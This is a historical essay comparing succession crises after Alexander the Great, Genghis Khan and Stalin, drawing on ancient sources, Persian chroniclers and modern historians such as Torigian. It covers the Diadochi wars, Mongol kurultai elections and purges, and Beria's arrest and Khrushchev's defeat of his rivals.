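The two kings fared no better in Macedon. Eurydice sided with Cassander, and Polyperchon brought in Olympias, Alexander's mother. When their armies met in 317, Eurydice's men changed sides without a fight, out of respect for Olympias and the memory of her son. *Diodorus on the death of Philip Arridaeus* recounts how Olympias walled up Eurydice and her husband Philip, had him stabbed and sent her a sword, a noose and hemlock to choose from. Olympias also killed a hundred of Cassander's leading friends, and because of the killings she lost much of the loyalty that had won her the kingdom. Cassander besieged her, had her put to death and took charge of Roxane and the young Alexander IV.

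In 311 the exhausted generals made peace. Cassander would be general in Europe until the boy king, Alexander IV, came of age, Lysimachus and Ptolemy would keep Thrace and Egypt, and Antigonus would command in Asia. The treaty recognised the boy as heir to the whole empire, so each general might lose everything once he came of age. Some Macedonians were already saying that Cassander should release the boy. Cassander had him and his mother, Roxane, secretly murdered, probably in 310 or 309. *Diodorus on the end of the Argeads* (2000) observes that this also relieved Antigonus, Ptolemy and Lysimachus, because each could now hope to be a king. Polyperchon put forward Barsine's son as a rival candidate, then killed him in a deal with Cassander. Antigonus had Cleopatra killed before she could marry Ptolemy.

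In 306, after his son Demetrius destroyed Ptolemy's fleet off Cyprus, Antigonus took the title of king for them both. The other generals also took it within a couple of years. Historians disagree about what the title meant. Strootman thinks it was a claim to the whole empire, because it came with the diadem, a headband that Alexander had worn as king of Asia. He also reports Richard Billows's more modest view that Antigonus chiefly wanted to pass his power to Demetrius. A son could inherit a crown but not a governor's post, which went back to whoever had appointed the governor.

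Seleucus and Lysimachus, with help from Cassander, defeated and killed Antigonus, then about eighty, at Ipsus in Asia Minor in 301. Demetrius had routed the cavalry facing him but chased it too far, and Seleucus's elephants blocked his way back. The winners divided Antigonus's lands, then quarrelled among themselves. Lysimachus later executed his own heir, Agathocles, whose supporters fled to Seleucus and urged him to invade. In 281 Seleucus killed Lysimachus in battle at Corupedium, in western Asia Minor.

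### Did the empire have to split?

Control of Alexander's empire was still shifting in the 280s, so *Diadochi 1* oversimplifies when it treats the matter as settled by 300 BC, with three large parts that roughly matched his possessions in Europe, Asia and Egypt. In the 280s Lysimachus held Macedon, Thrace and much of Asia Minor together, and after winning at Corupedium, Seleucus had a claim by conquest to nearly everything outside Egypt. Seleucus crossed to Europe to take Macedon, but a disinherited son of Ptolemy murdered him on the way.

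Strootman argues that the other generals wanted the whole empire as much as Antigonus did, contrary to the old idea that they sensibly settled for a part. Near Eastern kings had claimed to rule the world for two thousand years, and anyone who replaced Alexander had to claim the same. Ptolemy built a maritime empire well beyond Egypt, and Seleucus reconquered the east as far as the Indus. The argument is convincing about how the new kings presented themselves, but less so about what they would risk. Strootman's own examples include kings of the second millennium BC who claimed universal rule at home but wrote to one another as equals. Ptolemy also turned down the regency when he could have had it.

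Even if every general wanted the whole empire, their fear of one another could still have kept it divided. Whoever came closest to reuniting it could dismiss the others, who had little reason to trust a promise to leave them alone. So the others formed coalitions against Perdiccas and later against Antigonus, who had expelled governors in Asia once he was able to. The coalitions broke up after they won.

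Money and soldiers could either divide the empire or reunite it. A governor with a treasury could raise an army quickly, as Eumenes did in 318 when he hired more than 10,000 infantry and 2,000 cavalry. But hired men, and many Macedonians too, would join whoever beat them. Antigonus built much of his strength from the armies of men he had defeated, so one or two good battles might have reunited Asia and Macedon under a single ruler. Egypt was harder to retake. Perdiccas, and then Antigonus in 306, failed to conquer it because of its river and desert, and one man controlled its revenues for forty years. It would probably have broken away under any capable governor, once there was no adult king to recall him. The division between Europe and Asia owed far more to luck, including the stumble that threw Craterus under his own cavalry's hooves and the murder of Seleucus.

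Dividing the empire ended the quarrel over who should succeed Alexander, mainly because every member of his family with a serious claim was dead. The new kings' sons inherited from their fathers. When Seleucus was murdered, his son Antiochus, already his co-ruler, kept most of Asia. The borders remained in dispute. Ptolemy had occupied southern Syria during the Ipsus campaign and refused to give it up, and by Strootman's count his descendants and those of Seleucus fought nine wars.

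## Why did Mongol successions end in civil war?

Unlike Alexander, who left no heir able to rule, Genghis Khan left several. He had united the peoples of the Mongolian steppe in 1206 and then conquered much of northern China and Central Asia. When he died in August 1227, he had grown sons who had commanded armies, and he had named one of them, Ögedei, as his heir. The Mongols also had an assembly that could confirm the choice, and Ögedei took the throne without a fight. But the next succession took five years, and the one after it ended in a purge. In 1260 two of Genghis's grandsons went to war for the throne, and the empire never reunited.

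Most of the story comes from two Persian historians who worked for the winning side, the family of Tolui, Genghis's youngest son by his chief wife. Juvaini served Tolui's sons, and Rashid al-Din wrote about fifty years later for Tolui's descendants in Iran. Both had good reason to present Tolui's branch as the rightful one.

### How the Mongols made a khan

After Genghis died in 1227, the great khan, to whom all other khans answered, had to be his descendant in the male line. The serious candidates came from four branches, founded by his sons Jochi, Chaghatai, Ögedei and Tolui, and no agreed rule ranked them. Juvaini has Ögedei himself say that Mongol custom favoured the youngest son of the senior household, which would have meant Tolui. Other princes appealed to seniority, or to a dead khan's wishes. There was also little precedent for inheritance from father to son. Jones (2021), in *The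 Objects of Loyalty in the Early Mongol Empire*, points out that the title had passed between different branches before Genghis, who made his brothers and nephews swear to keep it among his own descendants.

A khan could nominate his successor, but the nominee still had to be elected at a kurultai, an assembly of the family's princes and princesses and the leading commanders and officials. When a khan died, a regent governed the empire and summoned the kurultai. Regents ruled for about 10 of the 53 years between 1206 and 1259. The first was Tolui, a son of the late khan, and the next two were each the widow of the khan who had just died. Jones suggests that the family may have stopped using sons as regents because a son could take control of the empire's resources and skip the election.

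A widow could still campaign for her own son during the months or years it took to gather everyone for an election. Sinor's *The Acquisition, the Legitimation, the Confirmation and the Limitations of Political Power* describes the key roles that candidates' mothers played in the long and intense lobbying before the elections of 1246 and 1251.

The assembly was partly a ceremony. The chosen man was expected to refuse, and according to Juvaini, Ögedei refused for forty days while the princes drank and wore a different colour each day. On the forty-first they took off their hats, slung their belts across their backs, led him to the throne by the hands and knelt three times. He then opened the treasury and gave everyone a share. When Ögedei's son Güyük became khan in 1246, the princes also promised in writing not to change his commands.

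These promises bound the people who made them, so attendance mattered a great deal. In Jones's account, a kurultai's decisions were binding only as long as people widely considered the kurultai legitimate. There seems to have been no fixed quorum, and no agreed rule for what should happen if a regent delayed. A prince who expected to lose therefore did better to stay at home, where he could avoid swearing loyalty to his rival in front of the whole family and later say that the election was invalid. Hodous (2013) finds considerable flexibility and room for negotiation in the kurultai and in Mongol law generally. This flexibility was useful when the family wanted to agree, but it gave them no way to settle whether a disputed election counted.

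### Why Ögedei's succession held

In Juvaini's deathbed scene, Genghis reminds his sons of a fable about a snake with many heads and has them confirm in writing that they will accept Ögedei as his successor. The details are doubtful, because Rashid al-Din has only Ögedei and Tolui present and reports that two of the other sons in Juvaini's scene had died young. But *The Secret History of the Mongols*, an anonymous Mongol work, also describes Genghis choosing Ögedei, so Genghis probably did nominate him.

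Tolui governed for two years as regent. Chinese sources claim that he wanted to put off the kurultai, but that Yelü Chucai, one of his father's ministers, pressed him to hold it. Tolui was the only man who might have kept the throne from Ögedei. Jochi had died in the same year as their father, and Chaghatai, now the eldest, insisted on following their father's wishes. With Chaghatai and Ögedei against him, and his own promise on record, Tolui had little to gain from resisting.

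Ögedei also protected those who had opposed him by pardoning all offences committed before his accession. Jones thinks this cleared Tolui of sending out a plundering expedition without consulting the family. No later khan of the united empire began so gently. Ögedei was less careful afterwards. After Tolui died, he moved several thousand troops from Tolui's family to his own son Köten and ordered Tolui's widow, Sorqoqtani, to marry Güyük. She accepted the loss of the troops but refused the marriage.

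### Did a succession save Hungary?

Ögedei died in December 1241, while a Mongol army under Jochi's son Batu was occupying Hungary. The army left suddenly in the spring of 1242. The traditional explanation is that the princes went home to choose a new khan. Haw (2013), in *The deaths of two Khaghans*, supports this by comparing the withdrawal with one in 1260, when the Mongols broke off a successful invasion of southern China after the great khan Möngke died. Haw concludes that the deaths were the basic reasons for both withdrawals, though the full explanation is more complex.

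Büntgen and Di Cosmo (2016), in *Climatic and environmental aspects of the Mongol withdrawal from Hungary*, put more weight on the weather. Tree rings and written records point to warm, dry summers from 1238 to 1241, followed by a cold, wet start to 1242. They argue that the Hungarian plain turned to marsh, reducing the pasture and slowing the cavalry, and that the destruction of the war contributed to famine. Pinke, Ferenczi and colleagues (2017), in *Climate of doubt*, reject this argument. They cite a letter in which King Béla IV of Hungary told the pope that the Mongols could have settled and kept their herds there. *Reply to ‘Climate of doubt’* counters that the king wrote in 1250, for political purposes, and was not describing the spring of 1242.

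Batu's withdrawal from Hungary is an imperfect parallel to 1260, because Kublai turned back from southern China to seek the throne for himself, whereas Batu did not want it and never went to the kurultai. Batu may still have had a political reason to leave. Peter Jackson's *Encyclopaedia Iranica* entry, *Güyük Khan*, recounts how Batu and Güyük had quarrelled on the western campaign and remained enemies, and Batu feared that Güyük would be the next khan. A prince in that position would want his army close to his own lands, regardless of the condition of Hungary's pastures.

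### The heir Ögedei wanted, and the son he got

Ögedei had wanted his grandson Shiremün to succeed him, but his widow Töregene wanted her eldest son, Güyük. She became regent instead of another widow, Möge, by giving generous gifts and writing to Chaghatai and the other princes for their support. Rashid al-Din, however, claims that Töregene seized power by trickery, and that Chaghatai could not have approved because he had died before Ögedei. Jones suspects that this was a convenient mistake, since an illegitimate regent would make Güyük's election look illegitimate too.

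While the throne was empty, Genghis's youngest brother, Temüge, set out with troops for the late khan's camp. One of the princes met him on the way, and news came that Güyük had reached his own lands. Temüge pretended he had come to mourn and turned back. He was later executed for the attempt.

According to Juvaini, the assembly considered three candidates. Genghis had once spoken of Köten as a possible ruler, but Köten was sickly. Shiremün was still a child. Güyük was the eldest of the brothers and had the most experience and the most frightening reputation. His mother supported him, as did Sorqoqtani and her sons. Batu pleaded illness and sent his brothers. On 24 August 1246, nearly five years after Ögedei's death, the princes put Güyük on the throne. Rashid al-Din says he accepted only on condition that the throne stay in his branch of the family.

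Güyük began by taking revenge. He had his mother's closest adviser, Fatima, tortured and drowned on a charge of witchcraft, and he replaced the ruler of Chaghatai's lands, Qara Hülegü, with a friend of his own. In 1247 he marched west with an army. People believed he was going to attack Batu, who prepared to meet him, but Güyük died on the way in April 1248. William of Rubruck, a Franciscan friar who visited the Mongols a few years later, heard one account that Güyük had been poisoned and another that he had died in a drunken brawl with one of Batu's brothers. Encyclopaedia Iranica credits his death with averting a major war.

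### Möngke's election and the purge

Batu, now the senior prince, confirmed Güyük's widow, Oghul Qaimish, as regent, but then undermined her by calling an assembly himself. It met in about 1249 at Ala Qamaq, in his territory, and chose Möngke, Sorqoqtani's eldest son. Batu argued that Ögedei's family had lost its right to control the succession when it ignored Ögedei's wish for Shiremün to succeed him. This argument supported the claim of Shiremün, who was still alive, but Batu used it to take the throne from the whole family.

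The losers had good grounds for calling the meeting at Ala Qamaq invalid. Regents had summoned earlier kurultais, which met in the Mongol homeland between the Onon and Kerulen rivers. The senior princes of Ögedei's and Chaghatai's branches were absent from Ala Qamaq. Jones observes that even Juvaini, who favoured Möngke, avoids calling it a kurultai, and those who attended agreed that they would need a proper one in Mongolia. But Batu and Sorqoqtani treated the matter as settled. They wrote to the absent princes with promises and threats, sometimes saying that the decision was final and sometimes that the princes could discuss it if they came.

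Some of the princes tried to stop Möngke by force and failed. His side made them do homage to him before the kurultai of 1251, and his chief judge made it a capital crime to stay away from a kurultai or to hold an unlawful one, so the boycott no longer protected anyone. Many of those who attended under duress were executed afterwards, as were Güyük's minister Chinqai, aged 83, and Shiremün's mother. Oghul Qaimish reminded Möngke that he had promised in writing to keep the throne in Ögedei's line. Möngke's judge tortured her, put her on trial naked, and had her wrapped in felt and thrown into a river.

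Both sides appealed to Genghis's law throughout. Möngke's supporters complained that Ögedei's family had executed one of Genghis's daughters without consulting the rest of the family, which they said the law required. Möngke's side then killed Shiremün, Güyük's son Naqu and several of Chaghatai's descendants, also without consulting the family. Sinor describes the elections of Güyük and Möngke as fiercely contested "by peaceful means", which is accurate for the lobbying but omits the killing of Möngke's opponents.

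### Two assemblies and three wars

Möngke gave his brothers Kublai and Hulagu large commands at opposite ends of the empire, Kublai in China and Hulagu in the Middle East. After Möngke died in 1259, his youngest brother, Ariq Böke, held a kurultai in Mongolia, the traditional place, while Kublai held his own at Shangdu, his base in northern China. Each assembly lacked the other man's supporters, so neither could settle the succession.

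The war lasted until 1264, and supplies did much to decide it. Rashid al-Din explains that Karakorum, the Mongol capital, depended on food carted from China, which Kublai cut off. Kublai and his brother Ariq Böke each tried to install a friendly khan in Chaghatai's lands in Central Asia. Ariq Böke's choice, Alghu, kept the supplies he had gone there to collect and changed sides. Ariq Böke ran short of food and allies, and surrendered.

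Berke, Batu's brother and now the ruler of Jochi's lands, had helped put Möngke on the throne but felt poorly repaid. Hulagu had executed some of Berke's relatives who were serving in the western army, and held territory in the Caucasus that Jochi's family claimed under Genghis's original division. Berke waited until Möngke was dead and attacked Hulagu in 1262. He wrote to the sultan of Egypt that Hulagu had broken Genghis's law and that he himself was fighting for Islam. Berke was a Muslim, and Hulagu had sacked Baghdad in 1258 and killed the caliph. Many of Jochi's soldiers in Hulagu's army fled home or joined the Egyptians. Nobody could judge the dispute because there was no great khan whom both men obeyed.

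Kaidu, a grandson of Ögedei, kept fighting Kublai's side for much longer. He claimed that Genghis had reserved the throne for Ögedei's line, and he built a new state in Central Asia, mostly from lands that had belonged to Chaghatai's descendants. In 1267 he met the ruler of Chaghatai's branch and an envoy from Jochi's, and they agreed to attack the lands of Tolui's descendants. The three allies had fought one another shortly before and did so again soon after. Kaidu was still at war when he died in 1301.

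### Why later khans could not repeat 1229

Genghis had few enough sons to bargain with them in person. The next generation was much larger. Juvaini lists seven brothers from Jochi's branch alone at the kurultai of 1229, and all of them could have sons. Nobody could get a promise from every possible claimant, or speak with Genghis's authority to those he had never met.

The princes also had more resources for war in 1260 than in 1229. Genghis had given his relatives lands and peoples in perpetuity, and their heirs inherited troops as well. These shares were still new in 1229, but by 1260 their holders had taxes, officials and soldiers of their own, many of whom had never served the great khan directly. Kublai could beat Ariq Böke, but he would have had to cross half of Asia to make Berke obey him.

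Each succession left behind people who wanted to reverse it. Qara Hülegü, whom Güyük had removed, supported Möngke and got his position back, along with orders to execute the man who had replaced him. Kaidu's grievance was the purge of 1251, and Berke's was Hulagu's executions. After 1251 every prince also knew that a loser who submitted could be killed. Within a generation the Mongols seem to have moved towards the pattern in Egorov and Sonin's model where every winner kills the loser. They did not fully reach it, since Kublai spared Ariq Böke's life, though he executed many of his followers.

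### Did the fighting choose the best man?

The historian Joseph Fletcher thought these wars were how the system was supposed to work. In *The Mongols: Ecological and Social Perspectives* (1986), he argued that herders on the steppe could manage without a great ruler. They would follow one who led them to victory and plunder, but their loyalty was to him and lapsed when he died, so his successor had to win it again. Fletcher called the resulting rule tanistry, after the Celtic custom of choosing a chief from among the ruling kin. The throne should go to the most capable member of the family, and they might have to fight to find out who that was. The winner would have shown that he could lead an army and gathered the followers he needed to rule.

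Ability seems to have mattered in Mongol successions, but so did inherited right. Sinor argues that Inner Asian peoples elected a leader in recognition of what he had already done, and the electors of 1246 did prefer an experienced man to a child. *Rise of the Chinggisid Dynasty* questions the picture of steppe politics as a fluid affair of charisma and personal bonds, arguing that it was fundamentally structured by hereditary divisions of the population, institutions of succession and the inherited rights of princes and nobles. The Mongols' own quarrels also suggest that ability was not all that counted, since Oghul Qaimish brought up a written promise and Batu brought up Shiremün.

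It is also unclear that the contests selected the most capable candidate. His mother's position as regent helped Güyük, and control of the grain supply helped Kublai. If gaining such allies and resources counts as ability, then the winner is the most capable by definition, and the theory cannot be wrong. Fletcher's account works best for contests that produce a single ruler of the whole empire. It fits the 1260s less well, when Kublai, Berke and Hulagu all kept their thrones and the empire they might have competed to rule broke up.

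### The khanates that remained

Four large states came out of the wars: Kublai's in China and Mongolia, Hulagu's in Iran, Jochi's on the western steppe and Chaghatai's in Central Asia. Hulagu's successors kept asking Kublai to confirm them, but they took power without waiting for his answer. Hulagu's son Abaqa took the throne at a regional kurultai in 1265 and received Kublai's confirmation in 1270. In 1304 the khans made peace, and the ruler of Iran wrote to the king of France that post stations once again connected all the Mongol lands, but the peace soon failed.

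Succession remained dangerous inside the khanates. In Iran, Arghun overthrew his uncle Ahmad Tegüder in 1284 and held his kurultai afterwards. Jones counts only three rulers of Iran whom a kurultai elected after discussion. Rulers in Iran and elsewhere purged rival princes and gave more power to commanders from outside the family. This made a princely revolt less likely, but may also have left the dynasty short of capable leaders when it lost Iran and China in the mid-fourteenth century.

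Even so, Genghis's family did far better than Alexander's, which was extinct within about fifteen years of his death. Descent from Genghis remained so valuable that in 1364 Amir Husayn, a Central Asian strongman who lacked it, appointed one of Genghis's descendants as a puppet khan. Genghis's descendants still governed the Uzbek khanate in the late sixteenth century, more than three hundred years after they had stopped obeying a single ruler.

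## How did Stalin's heirs defeat Beria, and each other?

Birth counted for almost nothing in the struggle to succeed Stalin. His surviving son, Vasily, was a general, but nobody proposed him for high office, and the police arrested him within two months of his father's death. The serious contenders had only the posts that Stalin had given them, not lands or royal blood. The Communist Party had written rules for choosing its leaders, but Stalin had ignored them for years. *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (Torigian, 2022) describes power struggles in such regimes as a "knife fight with weird rules".

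Stalin died on 5 March 1953, days after a stroke at his country house near Moscow. His lieutenants had good reason to act fast. In October 1952 he had attacked two of his oldest colleagues, Vyacheslav Molotov and Anastas Mikoyan, before the Central Committee, the assembly of senior officials that was supposed to choose the party's leadership. He had also replaced the Politburo, the small committee at the top, with a Presidium of 25 members, many of them young and little known. According to *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion*, historians agree that he meant to liquidate the older leaders.

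While Stalin lay dying, his heirs cut the Presidium to ten members, dropped the younger men and restored Molotov and Mikoyan. Only a party congress had the authority to approve these changes. Löwenhardt, Ozinga and van Ree call this a revolt of the old Politburo against its dead leader, though by Torigian's account Stalin was still alive at the time.

Lavrentiy Beria, who had run Stalin's secret police, nominated Georgy Malenkov as premier, and Malenkov then read out the other appointments. Five men came out of the meeting with the posts that mattered most:

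| Leader | Post | What he controlled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malenkov | Premier | The government, from the post that Lenin and Stalin had held |
| Beria | Interior minister and a first deputy premier | Police, secret police, the leaders' bodyguards and the atomic programme |
| Molotov | Foreign minister and a first deputy premier | Diplomacy; he also had the most prestige as an old revolutionary |
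| Bulganin | Defence minister and a first deputy premier | The armed forces |
| Khrushchev | Central Committee secretary | The party's own staff |

Nikita Khrushchev's post looked the weakest. Malenkov was also a party secretary but gave up that position within days, which left Khrushchev in charge of the party apparatus, though he did not become first secretary until September.

### The policeman as reformer

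Beria's new interior ministry, the MVD, combined the ordinary police with the secret police, which had been a separate ministry. He used it to undo some of Stalin's worst abuses. An amnesty in March freed more than a million prisoners. In April he banned torture and publicly repudiated the Doctors' Plot, a case in which Stalin's police had accused Kremlin doctors, most of them Jewish, of murdering Soviet leaders. In May he proposed ending restrictions on where Soviet citizens could live.

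He also reported on the non-Russian republics. In one memorandum, he stated that the authorities had arrested, killed or exiled 270,000 Lithuanians, a tenth of the population, between 1944 and 1952. He blamed the failure to defeat the Lithuanian resistance partly on the lack of Lithuanians in the local police and party leadership.

His colleagues mostly agreed with these policies. The Presidium endorsed the memoranda on Lithuania and Ukraine, and Khrushchev wrote a similar one about Latvia. They objected to Beria taking the credit and going around the party. In *Beria is Condemned* (1953), minutes published by Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, the Central Committee official Shatalin accepts that the doctors were innocent but complains that Beria had the MVD announce it in a special communiqué. Beria had also been appointing and dismissing people without the Central Committee's permission.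 In *Letter from Beria to Malenkov, 1 July 1953*, written in custody, he conceded that sending out MVD memoranda with party decisions had made it look as if the police were correcting the party.

The dispute over East Germany is harder to judge. The country was in crisis, and many memoirs describe a furious argument in the Presidium on 27 May 1953, in which Beria supposedly wanted to give up on socialism there. Some historians have thought he would have accepted a united, neutral and capitalist Germany. But the historians Mark Kramer and Aleksei Filitov, whom Torigian follows, conclude from the archives that his position was close to Molotov's. After workers rose across East Germany on 17 June, his rivals needed someone to blame. Beria told his interrogators that he had only wanted to build socialism there more carefully. He had good reason to lie, but the memoirs that contradict him also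 disagree with one another on basic points, and the people who wrote them were describing a man already condemned as a traitor.

### Why his friends turned on him

Beria tried hard to make the other leaders like him. He released Molotov's wife from prison the day after Stalin's funeral, cleared the name of Kaganovich's dead brother and suggested building country houses for the leadership. Khrushchev told the Central Committee that Beria complained if Khrushchev went a day without telephoning him, and that he had begun to wonder why Beria showed him so much love.

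None of this outweighed what Beria might do to the other leaders. He had the police files, and nearly all of his colleagues had signed or carried out orders for Stalin's repressions. By the summer he had arrested Mikhail Ryumin, a former police investigator who could have incriminated both Malenkov and Khrushchev. He had also proposed arresting a former security minister who was Malenkov's protégé. Bulganin later announced that the Presidium had confiscated recordings of five leaders from Beria, but Beria denied ordering any eavesdropping on them. Malenkov and Khrushchev recalled in 1957 that they had been afraid to talk in Malenkov's home, though it turned out nobody had been listening there.

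Torigian finds no reliable evidence that Beria was planning a coup, but Beria's colleagues had reason to act without waiting to find out. Molotov later called the story of a planned coup foolishness, but said they had believed it and could not take the risk. Alexander's generals had united against Perdiccas out of a similar fear.

### The arrest

By his own account, Khrushchev approached Malenkov first. According to Time's *Khrushchev*, drawn from his memoirs, he warned Malenkov that Beria was "sharpening his knives". Malenkov was essential because he was premier and Beria's closest ally. Molotov agreed readily and thought that dismissing Beria would not be enough. Khrushchev also approached Kliment Voroshilov, the head of state, but Voroshilov began by loudly praising Beria, so Khrushchev did not tell him the plan.

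When Khrushchev asked Lazar Kaganovich to join the plot against Beria, Kaganovich asked who else supported it. Khrushchev named Malenkov, Bulganin, Molotov and Saburov. Together with Khrushchev, they made up a majority of the Presidium, not counting Beria, and Kaganovich joined them. Kaganovich denied asking the question, and claimed that he had suggested weakening Beria without removing him. Khrushchev spoke to Mikoyan only on the morning of the arrest. Mikoyan agreed that Beria should lose control of the police, but wanted to put him in charge of the oil industry.

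The plotters needed soldiers because the bodyguards in the next room took orders from Beria. If the plotters had simply voted to dismiss him, he could have had them all arrested. One marshal refused the job, but General Kirill Moskalenko, who commanded Moscow's air defences, accepted it. About ten other officers joined him, including Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the most famous Soviet commander of the Second World War. Zhukov agreed readily because Beria had once tried to have him arrested. According to Malenkov's assistant, Dmitry Sukhanov, Bulganin smuggled officers past the Kremlin guards in his car. The officers waited for a signal in a room by Malenkov's office.

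Nobody has found a transcript of the Presidium meeting of 26 June, and the participants' accounts conflict:

- In his memoirs, Khrushchev proposes that the Central Committee should dismiss Beria. Malenkov loses his nerve, skips the vote and presses a hidden button to summon the officers.
- Khrushchev told an adviser that he himself had proposed a military trial, that everyone had voted for it, and that he had given Moskalenko the order.
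- Malenkov's draft speech asks only for Beria to lose his deputy premiership and take over the oil industry.
- Sukhanov makes Malenkov the hero. In his version Khrushchev and Bulganin were Beria's accomplices, and helped Malenkov to save their own lives.

Sukhanov's version is the least believable, because it reverses nearly everyone else's and flatters his employer. But he agrees with the officers that some of the leaders did not know the arrest was coming. Several jumped from their seats when the soldiers entered, and Zhukov thought they suspected a military coup.

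The officers held Beria in a lounge until around midnight, when thirty armed men replaced the Kremlin guards outside. They drove him to a garrison and later moved him to an underground bunker. The commander of the Moscow military district was a Beria supporter, so Zhukov arranged an exercise in Kalinin, north-west of the capital, that the commander had to attend, and Moskalenko took over his command. Two tank divisions moved into Moscow and troops surrounded the MVD's buildings. The police did not resist, probably because their chief was already a prisoner and they would have had to fight the army.

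### Making it look legal

The Central Committee met in early July to approve what the Presidium had already done. Under the party's constitution, a member had the right to attend any discussion of his own conduct, and expelling someone from the committee took two-thirds of its votes. But the Presidium kept Beria in his bunker, so he could not point out how weak the charges were or make accusations of his own. Shatalin presented an inventory of women's underwear from Beria's office and a bodyguard's list of his mistresses. Foreign governments could learn very little. *Downfall of Beria* (1953), a British telegram of 18 July from the Commonwealth Relations Office, described the evidence as "fragmentary and conflicting".

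The Presidium also replaced the chief prosecutor with a more pliable one, Roman Rudenko. Marshal Konev, who protested that he knew nothing about the law, presided over a special court of eight. Moskalenko, who had arrested Beria, was also a member. In December the court tried Beria in secret with six associates, and all seven were shot. According to a CIA study, every co-defendant was an MVD official or had worked under Beria in the security forces, so the trial also removed much of his police network.

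The surviving leaders then reduced the power of the police. They destroyed the compromising material on Zhukov and put army officers into the MVD. In 1954 they separated the secret police from the MVD again and made it a committee, the KGB. Kaganovich thought the party could control a committee more easily than a ministry.

### Khrushchev against his former allies

Malenkov tried to lead by consensus. He objected when the party newspaper, *Pravda*, gave his speech at Stalin's funeral more prominence than Beria's and Molotov's, and he told the Central Committee that they were all Stalin's successors. In August 1953 he promised more consumer goods and lower farm taxes, and grateful peasants named an overfilled glass of moonshine after him. His colleagues accused him of seeking "cheap popularity".

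Khrushchev led the move to depose Malenkov as premier in early 1955, using Malenkov's long association with Beria against him. Molotov helped, and later regretted it. Malenkov stayed on the Presidium, and Bulganin replaced him as premier, though Molotov and Voroshilov had proposed Khrushchev. Despite Molotov's support, Khrushchev got the Central Committee to criticise him that summer and forced him out of the foreign ministry in 1956.

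In May 1957 Khrushchev transferred much of the management of industry from Moscow ministries to the regions, and complained about Molotov to an audience of intellectuals. Seven of the eleven full members of the Presidium decided to remove Khrushchev before he could remove them. The seven included Molotov, Malenkov, Kaganovich, Bulganin and Voroshilov.

Brown (2025), in *‘She Saved Him’*, reconstructs the attempt to remove Khrushchev from the original shorthand record of the Central Committee meeting that followed. On Tuesday 18 June, the plotters met in the morning, took him to lunch and demanded a Presidium session that afternoon. Two of his allies were away, leaving six votes against him and two for him. Zhukov, now defence minister but without a vote on the Presidium, was with his troops 65 kilometres from Moscow. Bulganin had let him go there to keep him out of the way.

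Before the session, Mikoyan whispered to Ekaterina Furtseva, the head of the Moscow party and the only woman in the leadership, that something was wrong. She told Leonid Brezhnev that they had to reach Zhukov. Brezhnev slipped out of a press conference to telephone, then drove back at 120 kilometres an hour. The sources disagree about which of them reached Zhukov. The session ended that evening without a formal vote because several participants had other engagements.

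Once everyone had returned to Moscow, the Presidium was seven to four against Khrushchev, still enough to dismiss him. His supporters stalled with long speeches while military aircraft and KGB cars brought in Central Committee members from across the country. Zhukov refused to accept the Presidium's decision and suggested arresting the plotters. On the Friday, about twenty Central Committee members got into the building and demanded a meeting of the full committee. Mikoyan thought a delay of two or three hours might have changed the result.

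At that meeting, Zhukov accused Molotov and Kaganovich of authorising the execution of 38,679 people during Stalin's terror. He read out the abuse they had written on a condemned marshal's plea for his life, and people in the hall shouted "Butchers!" Khrushchev had helped to organise repressions too, in Ukraine. But he had chosen most of the commission that investigated the files, and the KGB, which supplied the files, was run by his ally Ivan Serov.

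The meeting expelled Molotov, Malenkov and Kaganovich from the leadership as an "anti-party group". Khrushchev's editors later rewrote the transcript, removing more than three dozen of Zhukov's remarks. By then Khrushchev had dismissed Zhukov as well.

### Did policy, votes or force decide it?

Charles Bohlen, who had just left his post as American ambassador in Moscow, thought the events of June 1957 proved that collective leadership was real. He saw no sign that anyone had used or threatened force. His view became part of an older account in which reformers defeated conservatives by bargaining within the party, in a limited form of democracy. In political scientists' more formal version, a known group of officials chooses the leader, candidates compete by offering its members policies or rewards, and the police and army enforce the group's decision.

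Torigian rejects all three parts of this model. He argues that personal prestige and damaging information mattered more than policy, that contenders won by manipulating which body made the decision, and that commanders had some freedom to choose whose orders to obey. In *Elite Power Struggles After Stalin and Mao*, an interview with Kuo, he makes the same case for China, where Deng Xiaoping pushed out Mao's successor, whose policies differed little from Deng's.

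Beria's fall fits Torigian's account very well. His policies were popular and he rarely disagreed with his colleagues about substance, yet they broke the party's rules to remove him. In 1953, *Time*'s *Purge of the Purger* noted that Soviet policy kept softening after his arrest. Malenkov's defeat also counts against the idea that the most popular programme wins.

The events of June 1957 support Torigian less clearly. Zhukov's planes and the threat of arrests kept Khrushchev in the contest, but he also had a majority in the Central Committee. Many of its members were regional party officials who gained from his industrial reform and whose careers he could influence as first secretary. On paper, the Committee had the right to decide who led the party, so Khrushchev was following the written rules when he appealed to it, even though this broke with decades of practice. Prestige is also difficult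 to use as an explanation, because Molotov had far more of it than Khrushchev until Zhukov read out the files.

Shih, in a review of *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, accepts that control of armed men was crucial but thinks Torigian dismisses institutions too readily. The contenders all came from the top of the party, and no provincial official tried to seize power. Zhukov had the troops and the fame to bid for the leadership but never did, which Shih attributes to the deeply held principle that the party commands the army. Rules can also gain force because people keep following them, even without an outside enforcer. Wemheuer (2024), reviewing the book in *Slavic Review*, writes that Torigian sometimes takes memoirs and participants' statements too literally. The criticism is fair for Beria's letters from prison, though Torigian's case on Germany also rests on documents from before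 the arrest.

### Why so few people died

Stalin's purges had killed most of the Central Committee elected in 1934. The contest of 1953 to 1957 killed Beria, his six co-defendants and some other police officials, but no other member of the March 1953 Presidium. According to *Anti-Party Group*, Molotov went to Mongolia as ambassador, Malenkov to run a power station in Kazakhstan and Kaganovich to a potash works in the Urals. All three lived into their eighties or nineties. Khrushchev left Bulganin as premier until 1958, partly to hide how many of his colleagues had opposed him.

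After Beria's fall, Stalin's heirs spared the rivals they defeated, partly because they had destroyed the police's power to carry out a new terror. No leader after 1953 had a police force that could arrest the others on his word alone, and the army officers who had helped against Beria did not want to become executioners. Public trials would also have endangered the winners, because a defendant could have named Khrushchev's victims along with his own. The heirs had also all lived in fear of Stalin. As in Egorov and Sonin's model, a winner who spared his rivals could hope to be spared if he later lost, as Khrushchev was when his colleagues forced him into retirement in 1964.

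Beria's colleagues had him executed, unlike the rivals who lost later, because they thought he would still be dangerous alive. He knew their secrets and had men in the police who might try to free him. Malenkov was no threat after he was sent to work at a power station, because he had no political office or armed followers.

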